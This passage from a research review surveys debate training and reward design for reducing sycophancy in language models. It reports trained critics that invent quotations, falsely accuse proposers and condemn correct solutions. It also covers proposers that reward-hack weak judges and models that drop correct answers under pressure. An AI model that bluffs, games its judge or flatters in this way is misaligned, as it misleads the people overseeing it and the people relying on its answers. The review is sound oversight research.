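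*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a theoretical reason to worry about wrong verdicts. In its model, the debaters never see the correct answer and learn only from the verdicts. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best debaters make *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need cause only about *k* extra mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. Wrong verdicts in debate can therefore cause several times as many extra mistakes as wrong labels do in ordinary learning.

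The same work constructs problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters cannot learn at all. Because these are worst cases, they don't predict what will happen with language models, but they show that making debaters compete harder is not always the best way to use a judge.

### Does a weaker judge need more debate?

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They also tried a longer debate in which the proposer could answer the critique. With this judge, training was least stable without a critic, more stable with one, and most stable when the proposer could also respond. The proposer's accuracy increased in the same order.

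With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as ordinary debate with the standard judge. A rebuttal did not help the standard judge in preliminary tests, probably because it was already handling the critiques adequately.

The debates were worse than these results suggest. When there was no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. This easily swayed the weakened judge. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capitals and made accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and reached better verdicts.

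Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges in debates between untrained models. This is consistent with the training result, because untrained critics had not learned to fabricate quotations and so left proposers less to correct.

### Can a critic learn to persuade the judge of the truth?

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main experiment, possibly because the critic couldn't find more errors or because it couldn't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested both explanations by freezing the proposer and using the known answers to train the critic in two ways.

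In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, it earned a reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly in this version.

The model could therefore learn to recognise errors, and persuading the judge seems to have been the harder part. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too reluctant to change its mind. The two rewards measure different things, so we can't compare the learning curves directly. But the result suggests that even a critic with a perfectly truthful objective may struggle if the judge can't follow its explanations.

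The judge's task may also have been harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. So even after the critic has shown that a step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the final answer is correct. This removes some of the advantage that debate is supposed to provide.

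### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics, which were not trained to win, did no better than having no critic, and neither did debates that allowed draws. Two methods without a critic did worse than the baseline. One asked the judge which of two solutions was better, and the other made the proposer write in short numbered steps. Comparing solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. So comparing two answers is no substitute for having a debater explain what is wrong with one of them.

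Arcadia Alignment, the group behind the simulated training by Gould and colleagues mentioned earlier, got a different result. For each of 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then simulated training by selecting the solutions that scored best and the critiques that lowered their scores the most.

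On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy as their win rate rose. Adding critiques reversed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of question. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because it had few questions and its estimates became noisier as selection got stronger.

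Both results may be right. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions separately for each question, so its proposer could not learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Kenton and colleagues' proposer could reuse tricks, and a frozen critic would never adapt to them. Their other results suggest that tricks learned on some problems easily carry over to others. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for known answers did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the model trained with a judge, probably because the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while the mathematics needed to solve them differs.

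### When the judge starts rejecting correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who in 2026 trained debaters based on Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics. Wells and colleagues used the same basic reward and also compared debate with training by the judge alone and with training on known answers. One version of their debate ended after the critique, while a longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

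With the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the proposer's accuracy rose in both versions, ending higher than after training with the judge alone but lower than after training on known answers. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well, because this judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. Sometimes the critic agreed with the proposer in its first turn, then declared the solution incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct answers over time, though the change was slower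 and smaller.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly solved by the model at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or over 500 words |
| Who speaks last | The critic in the main runs | The critic |
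| Proposer's accuracy | Rose and stayed high | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than in the baseline | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, even when it is right, and the critic speaks last. But Kenton and colleagues' main runs had both features, and the judge stayed fairly reliable. The two features may be necessary for the problem to occur, but they can't fully explain it.

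Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write. Easy problems also leave a critic few real errors to expose. If 95% of solutions are correct, only one in 20 contains an error, compared with more than one in four if 73% are correct. At 95%, almost all of the critic's possible gains come from attacking correct solutions.

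The length of the critiques could also matter. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times as much, which left more room for emotional language, and Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate until they introduced a word limit. The weaker Llama judge probably made this worse. The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

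The proposer in Wells and colleagues' experiment could still improve because its reward depended on *a* − *b*. A correct answer that usually loses is still worth giving if a wrong answer loses even more often. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones, since it teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In the formula, the two errors count equally, because raising *b* by 0.1 reduces the gain from being right as much as lowering *a* by 0.1. They differ as training continues, because a proposer can look for more wrong answers that the judge will accept but gains nothing by looking for correct answers that the judge will reject.

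This protection fades as the critic gets closer to winning every debate, because *a* and *b* both approach zero and so does the proposer's incentive to be right. Wells and colleagues' accuracy results also come from a single random seed. They describe their findings as signs that debate can work and do not claim that it beats the alternatives.

### A truthful answer, an honest critic or an accurate judge?

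Developers might use debate training to make a proposer's first answer true, a critic's objections honest, or a judge's verdicts accurate. The evidence is strongest for the proposer's first answer. Both teams found that a proposer trained with a critic became more accurate at mathematics than one trained with only a weak judge, but the advantage was modest in Kenton and colleagues' study, and Wells and colleagues did very few runs.

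This is enough for some purposes. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that, after training, they would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, a critic may even lie, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers.

The evidence suggests that this reward does not produce an honest critic. Critics in both experiments learned to object to correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues' critic did so despite an explicit instruction to confirm them. This would matter if a developer showed the critiques to users or relied on the critic to monitor a deployed system, because anyone reading an objection needs to know whether the critic would have objected even if the answer were correct. Preventing objections to correct answers would require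 a different reward, such as one that penalises false objections.

Results for the judge are mixed. Kenton and colleagues' critic slowed the judge's decline, while Wells and colleagues' critic caused a decline. Results from experiments without training are also mixed. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, an untrained critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how many correct answers the judge rejected. When Carro and colleagues gave model judges no false belief beforehand, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

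Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues measured sycophancy directly. Their problems involved no user with a mistaken belief, and the judge had no reason to prefer one answer over another. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy and tasks with no checkable answer as subjects for future work. Their critic stopped the proposer from winning with invented approval, which is one way of pleasing a judge. But that judge was missing errors, and it could often recognise them once the critic pointed them out. The person who wrote the business plan, however, may read a clear explanation of the double counting and still prefer to hear that the forecast is sound.

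## How can a reward favour correct objections over false ones?

Under a constant-sum reward, a critic receives almost no reward for confirming a correct answer, so it risks little by raising a false objection instead. A developer who wants an honest critic has to penalise false objections without discouraging the critic from raising real doubts.

### When should a critic object?

Suppose a critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability *p*. It gains *a* for a correct objection, loses *b* for a false one, and loses *m* for staying silent about an error. Staying silent about a correct answer earns nothing. Then

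expected reward for objecting = *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

expected reward for staying silent = −*pm*

Objecting is better when *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* > −*pm*, which simplifies to

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b* + *m*)

| Gain for a correct objection (*a*) | Loss for a false objection (*b*) | Loss for missing an error (*m*) | Object when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
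| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first row roughly matches a constant-sum reward, under which a critic should object however small its doubt. In the business plan example, a critic that is 60% sure the forecast counts customers twice should object under every rule except the third. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the developer. If missing an error does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the critic should object whenever *p* is above one third.

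This assumes that somebody knows which objections are correct. If the judge decides instead, and upholds false objections with probability *h*, each one earns *ha* − (1 − *h*)*b* on average, which is positive when *h* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = *b* = 1, a critic that is certain the answer is correct still gains by objecting if the judge upholds more than half of its false objections. Raising *b* to 3 raises that threshold to three quarters.

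A higher penalty therefore discourages bluffing, but it also discourages true objections that the judge might reject. The judge who leans towards F upholds the objection about double counting only 45% of the time. With *a* = *b* = 1, a critic that is certain of the error expects 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 for pointing it out, so it does better to keep quiet. Penalising missed errors doesn't help, because this judge doesn't think there is an error. If *b* is raised to 3, the critic loses 0.60 on average by raising a true objection, even with the judge who upholds 60% of them.

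### What if the critic is free to agree?

Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. Their critics, which had no debate training, seldom invented objections. When they misjudged a solution, they usually endorsed a wrong one. This is further evidence that the tendency to object to everything comes from the reward.

The proposers solved programming problems or visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that proposers defended without a critic. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. The table also gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution itself.

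| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
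| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, so the three successful pairings gained between 7 and 16 points. Plain accuracy on these pairings also rose, by about 8 to 11 points, which is a useful check because macro-F1 can rise just because a judge divides its verdicts more evenly. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent advocate did not produce the same benefit.

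A useful critic must classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the last two rows. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Both judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic to summarise. Because the conditions failed together, these pairings can't show which matters more. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage wasn't enough to make a critic useful.

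In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A judge that follows its critic this closely also repeats the critic's mistakes, so the benefit could disappear if training taught the critic to make false objections.

The same researchers have suggested a payoff rule for training debaters that are free to agree. If the debaters disagree, the one that is right gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses when it is correct. When each gain or loss is 1, this rule matches the last row of the first table, so the critic should object when it thinks the chance of an error is above one third.

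The rule also gives the proposer a strong incentive to be right. A wrong answer always gets a reward of −1, while a correct answer gets 0 if the critic agrees and 1 if the critic objects. But the proposer gets a positive reward only when the critic objects to a correct answer, so it could learn to make good solutions look suspicious. Giving the proposer the same reward for every correct answer would remove that incentive.

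These incentives work only if the payoffs depend on what is true. If they depend on the judge's verdict instead, two debaters that both call the business plan's forecast sound lose nothing, because the judge agrees with them, while a critic that objects loses 0.10 on average. No published experiment seems to have trained debaters with this rule.

### Paying for probabilities

A yes-or-no objection doesn't show how sure the critic is. If the threshold for objecting is one third, a critic that is 35% sure of an error objects just as one that is 99% sure does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* replaces the critic with an estimator, which must assign a probability to each claim made by the proposer, called the prover.

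The protocol is a response to a trick that works in debates where one side breaks its claim into parts. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime, then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding which one means factoring the number, which may take far too long. An honest critic that has to point to the false claim will usually lose.

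In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims and the estimator gives their probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question small enough for a person to check. Suppose the estimator gives the final claim a probability of *q* and the prover says this is too low. The prover receives 1 − *q* if the claim is true and loses *q* if it is false, while the estimator's reward is the exact opposite. If the claim's real probability is *π*, the prover expects

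*π*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *π*)*q* = *π* − *q*

An estimator that reports *q* = *π* loses nothing on average, whichever direction the prover chooses. If the estimator exaggerates its doubts, *q* is too low and the prover gains. In earlier rounds, each estimate is compared with the value implied by the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, so the estimator also loses if it contradicts itself.

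This defeats the trick with the prime number without requiring the estimator to find the false claim. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing none while giving the number no chance of being prime. If the prover picks a range and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is zero.

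The same structure could help with a judge who wants to hear good news. A debate about the sales forecast might end with the question of whether one line of a spreadsheet includes customers from another line. The plan's author may want the forecast to be sound, but has less room to misjudge a question this narrow. The theory assumes that people answer these final questions correctly, so a bias that affects even these answers would remain.

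### How strong is the guarantee?

The theory also requires an argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion drawn from them must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. A conclusion that needs ten subclaims all to be true has *ρ* = 10. A conclusion based on the majority result of many studies, two thirds of which support it, has *ρ* = 4. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

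If the prover's argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly, it can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. This second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, but a true argument may lose if it is unstable. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time.

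The reward for being right can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, it is 1/256 (about 0.004), while the prover can win or lose up to 1 in the last round alone. In practice, the estimator's mistakes could easily outweigh the incentive to tell the truth.

### What happened in training?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both roles on questions about long passages. A stronger model checked the final claims in place of a person. They trained the estimator with the Brier score, a penalty of (*y* − *q*)², where *q* is the probability it reports and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the estimator's actual estimate is *π*, its expected penalty is *π*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *π*)*q*², which is smallest when it reports that estimate (*q* = *π*).

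Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave almost every claim a probability near 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so the checker's answers were a noisy signal of whether the original answer was right.

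Guan and Hou argue that this failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The main model had only a billion parameters. They ran at most 100 iterations, updated the prover on every fifth one (about 20 times in all), and penalised it for moving away from the original model. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations and did no better. They also didn't test the kind of hidden flaw that the protocol is designed to handle, and they say their results don't refute the theory.

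The experiment shows that a well-designed reward helps little until the estimator can judge subclaims and the prover can write relevant ones. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims, then freezing it while the prover learns. The theory has a similar gap, since it proves that a good enough estimator exists but not that ordinary training will find one.

### Can a reward work without correct answers?

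Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a reward that needs neither correct answers nor human ratings. It comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

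score = log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share) + prediction score

The average here is a geometric mean, and the prediction score is a penalty that grows as the respondent's prediction gets further from the actual shares.

The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the forecast is unsound will expect this opinion to be more common than other people predict, and so expects to score best by reporting it. Mytsyk and colleagues apply the rule to 64 responses that one model gives to the same question. Suppose the user says the forecast is sound, and 60% of the responses agree. The table gives the first part of the score for two predictions.

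| Predicted share saying "sound" | Score for "sound" | Score for "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.22 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +0.18 | −0.22 |

Disagreeing earns a higher reward when the responses overestimate how many will agree with the user, and agreeing earns a higher reward when they underestimate it. The model therefore has to learn to predict its own sycophancy before the rule reliably discourages it. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise at first for this reason, and it did in four of the five runs that used the rule or part of it.

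They trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, on 800 true-or-false questions and tested it on another 100. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when the user stated an opinion, and was 80% accurate under this pressure. After training, it changed 4% of its answers and was 93% accurate. The next table compares these results with those from other rewards, in percentage points.

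| Reward | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | −19.0 | +13 |
| First part only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |

When the model also had to make predictions but the reward left out the prediction score, it gave the same answer to nearly everything. Peer Truth Serum, which doesn't ask for predictions, rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more if their shared answer is rare. The robust version of the original rule has better theoretical guarantees for small groups, but it gives no extra reward for rare answers, and it did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is responsible for the reduction in sycophancy. That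 doesn't explain why the prediction score helped by itself, since that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives.

The method was less successful on other models. Under the ordinary prompt, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models flipped their answers slightly more often after training. A Phi model flipped less often, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. In conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five models took longer to change their answers, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single run. Training also took about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples. Fine-tuning reduced flips further, to 1%, so the method makes most sense where labelled answers are scarce.

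The rule also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. It encourages a model to report what it already believes, and Mytsyk and colleagues note that this would preserve a mistaken belief. If the model hasn't noticed the double counting, it will learn to call the forecast sound more confidently. Strong sycophancy is also a problem, because a model that calls the forecast sound 98% of the time will produce no dissent in about 27% of groups of 64 answers, and the score then can't favour one answer over another. The method could make debaters less deferential before a debate, but a critic would still need a separate incentive to be correct.

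### Choosing whom to listen to

A correct minority can also keep its position if it doesn't have to read everything the majority writes. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe DEAR, a system for multi-agent debate. After each round, DEAR measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. One small network then chooses which of the other models' responses each model will see, and another adjusts how varied that model's next response will be. The language models don't change. Both networks learn from whether the group's final answer is correct, so DEAR needs known answers during training.

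With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary multi-agent debate and 66.6% for a vote among 16 answers sampled from a single model. On four sets of other questions, it scored 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate. In both cases, it used less than a third as much text per problem as ordinary debate. The networks had trained on only one set of each kind, so what they learned carried over to new questions. DEAR also helped stronger models, though the researchers trained the networks for these on different sets of questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 62.6% on mathematics, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate.

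Removing the network that chooses what each model reads hurt performance the most, particularly on hard problems. This fits the earlier finding that models weigh each other's responses too heavily. But DEAR measures only how similar the responses are, which doesn't show which ones are correct. It could help a group use a correct objection, but it doesn't encourage any model to raise one. If every model rates the forecast as sound, changing who reads whom won't produce an objection.

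### Can a challenge make a correct answer worse?

A critic's objection can also persuade the other model to give up a correct answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The user then told the model it was wrong, whatever it had answered, and asked it to reconsider. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in only 6.1%. Simply asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers.

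The user's challenge carried no information, because it contradicted every answer, right or wrong. The models started out 60.4% accurate, so these rates mean that they gave up about 32% of their correct answers and fixed about 15% of their wrong ones. If a critic's challenges had the same effect, they would improve the final answer only when the chance of an error exceeded

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.15) ≈ 0.68

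A critic with a threshold of one third would then do more harm than good in many of the cases where its reward favoured objecting.

This number is only a rough illustration. The reported changes of answer should have lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The study also used a single task that people find difficult, and models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that are now well behind the best. The user gave no reasons, whereas a critic that explains the double counting gives the proposer something to check, which should make it easier to tell a good objection from a bad one.

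The danger also depends on which answer the developer keeps. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, only the proposer's first answer counts, and a proposer that gives in needlessly during the debate loses reward. A system that lets the proposer revise its answer after each objection and shows users only the final version has neither protection.

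## How can human preference be combined with checkable answers?

When a question has a known answer, a program can check whether a debater is right without asking the judge. This provides the outside evidence that developers can't get by comparing reward models with one another. But developers rarely want to reward only correctness. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or usefulness, and a check of the final answer gives both the same score.

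Let *c* be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let *p* be its preference score, from 0 to 1. Developers can combine the two in three ways. A weighted sum adds them:

reward = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*p*

where *w* is the weight on correctness. A gate gives the preference reward only to answers that pass, so the reward is *c* × *p*. A ranking puts every answer that passes above every answer that fails, and uses preference only to order answers with the same result.

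### How much weight does correctness need?

In the business plan example, suppose the correct but unwelcome answer ("the forecast is unsound") scores 0.3 on preference and the sycophantic answer scores 0.9.

| Rule | Correct but unwelcome | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.675 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Gate | 0.30 | 0 |
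| Ranking | First | Second |

Without a check, the sycophantic answer wins by 0.6. Under the weighted sum, the correct answer wins if

*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.9(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must exceed 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. A larger gap in preference needs a larger weight. The gap can't be more than 1, so any weight above 0.5 is enough for every question, provided the check is always right.

Suppose instead that the check is wrong 10% of the time, for correct and incorrect answers alike. The correct answer then averages 0.9 for correctness and the sycophantic one 0.1. The condition becomes 0.8*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*), so *w* must exceed about 0.43. With the gate, the correct answer still scores higher, 0.27 to 0.09, and would do so at any error rate below 25%.

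An incomplete check can do more harm than these random errors. If the program only tests whether the spreadsheet's columns add up, it will pass the answer "the forecast is sound" every time, and raising *w* will strengthen the incentive to give that answer when it is wrong.

In a debate, the share of the judge's votes that a debater receives takes the place of *p*. The judge who leans towards F gives T's defender 45%. A developer could add a correctness score that keeps the debaters' total constant: 1 for a debater that is right when its opponent is wrong, 0 for that opponent, and 0.5 each if both are right or both are wrong. If this score has weight *w*, T's defender expects *w* + 0.45(1 − *w*) against F. Because the judge leans only slightly towards F, this exceeds 0.5 once *w* is above about 0.09.

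The developer wouldn't have to check every question. If the check alone decided a random tenth of the debates and the judge alone decided the rest, T's defender would expect 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, which is just enough as long as the debaters can't tell which questions the developer will check.

### Ranking by correctness first

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, tested the ranking rule. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A program checks each one, and a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result, supplies the preference score. The program then ranks the answers and converts each rank into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training encourages an answer (if positive) or discourages it (if negative). With *G* answers,

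advantage = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(*G* − 1)

and answers with identical scores share the average of their ranks. With six answers, the advantages run 2, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2, −2. If three of the six are correct, a wrong answer with the highest preference score of all comes fourth and gets −0.4. Ranking by preference alone would give it the maximum of 2.

The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters on three kinds of task: judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results, answering medical questions, and solving mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

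| Training | Bias in trials | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Correctness only | 57.7 | 62.7 | 37.4 |
| Ranking by preference only | 54.7 | No usable result | 37.1 |
| Correctness first, then preference | 59.5 | 65.2 | 42.1 |

A specialised method that checks each reasoning step did slightly better on the clinical trials (60.8%), but it needs steps that a program can check.

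On mathematics, the researchers also tried weighted sums. Accuracy was 36.0% with a weight of 0.2 on correctness, 37.5% with 0.5 and 39.5% with 0.8. The ranking beat all three on every test. The highest weight they tried did best, so a value between 0.8 and 1 might have narrowed the gap. The mathematics results come from a single run of each method.

The ranking didn't stop the model from exploiting the preference score, but the model lost less accuracy than it did with an unweighted sum. When Pronesti and colleagues trained with the ranking for three times as long, the average preference score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers became almost twice as long, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With the unweighted sum, the preference score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

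This method has a weakness when the model is very sycophantic. If all eight answers are wrong, only preference distinguishes them, and the most pleasing wrong answer gets an advantage of 2. A model that calls the forecast sound 98% of the time will produce eight wrong answers to 85% of such prompts. The gate gives all eight a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them, which is better than learning to flatter. A developer could add the same protection to the ranking by skipping any prompt where all the answers are wrong.

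The ranking can also discourage a correct answer that people dislike when most of the other answers are correct too. If seven of the eight pass, the least popular of the seven gets −1.43. This is reasonable if people dislike the answer because it is muddled, but less so if they dislike it because it is blunt about their mistake.

Pronesti and colleagues point out that if the check wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every answer that passes, whereas in a weighted sum its preference score could partly make up for the error. The preference score helps only when people tend to prefer correct answers, and for the business plan it would favour an incorrect one.

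These studies measured accuracy, not sycophancy. No user in the tasks had stated an opinion, and the preference score measured the quality of reasoning, which is very different from how much the author of a business plan enjoys the feedback on it.

### Training a model to hear other answers

In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, models still abandoned correct answers when the prompt promised them a reward, so the next step is to train them with an actual reward.

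Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained a model with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and receives +1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one. The training program then picks two of the solutions and presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as a different agent's. The model compares them, answers again, and receives the same reward if it is correct. In the more successful version, the program picks solutions with the model's two most common answers. It shuffles their order because the most common answer is usually right, and the model could otherwise learn to choose by position.

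The model gains reward by switching when the other solution is correct and by keeping its own when it is correct. The reward never depends on changing its mind in itself.

The researchers also explain why discussion alone may not help. They treat a model's belief as a tally of points for each answer. Suppose a model has 4 points for the correct answer and 6 for a wrong one, and reads five answers from models with the same belief. On average, two are correct and three are wrong, so the tally becomes 6 to 9 and the correct answer still has 40% of the points. If the model also examines the arguments, and this adds three points for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, the tally becomes 9 to 11, or 45%. Only the model's own scrutiny changes the correct answer's average share, and each further round changes it less because the tally keeps growing.

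The table shows the majority-vote accuracy of five copies of a model on four sets of mathematics problems, before and after one round of discussion. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers only when the model worked alone.

| Model | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | Self-debate: before | Self-debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
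| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion added between 1.7 and 4.9 points after self-debate training, but made almost no difference after ordinary training. For the 4B model, the average rate at which agents abandoned a correct answer fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, and the rate at which they corrected a wrong one rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because a shorter run that used fewer resources than ordinary training still reached 55.8% after discussion.

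Self-debate training also improved mixed teams. A team with three copies of the 4B model and two of the 3B model reached 52.4% after discussion with ordinary training and 55.4% with self-debate training. The best mixed team had three 4B models with self-debate training and two without. It reached 56.9%, but it had an advantage over teams that included the smaller model, and it still scored below the 57.7% reached by five 4B models that all had self-debate training. As in the earlier experiments with mixed teams, variety didn't make up for weaker members.

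The training didn't make the models immune to bad arguments. On the easiest set of problems, discussion still lowered the 4B team's accuracy by 1.1 points. In one case, the agents had to simplify (−*k* + 4) + (−2 + 3*k*), which is 2*k* + 2. Some agents turned to a different question about the coefficient of *k*, and more did the same after each round. Wrong answers on these problems were initially about three times as long as correct ones, and the researchers suspect that the longer answers dominated what the agents read.

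### Does a reward for correctness reduce deference?

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, measured deference more directly. A model first answers a question alone. It then sees the question again as part of a quiz with three to six simulated players, some of whom support its answer and some of whom oppose it. The prompt also includes four earlier rounds, which show how often those players agreed with the model.

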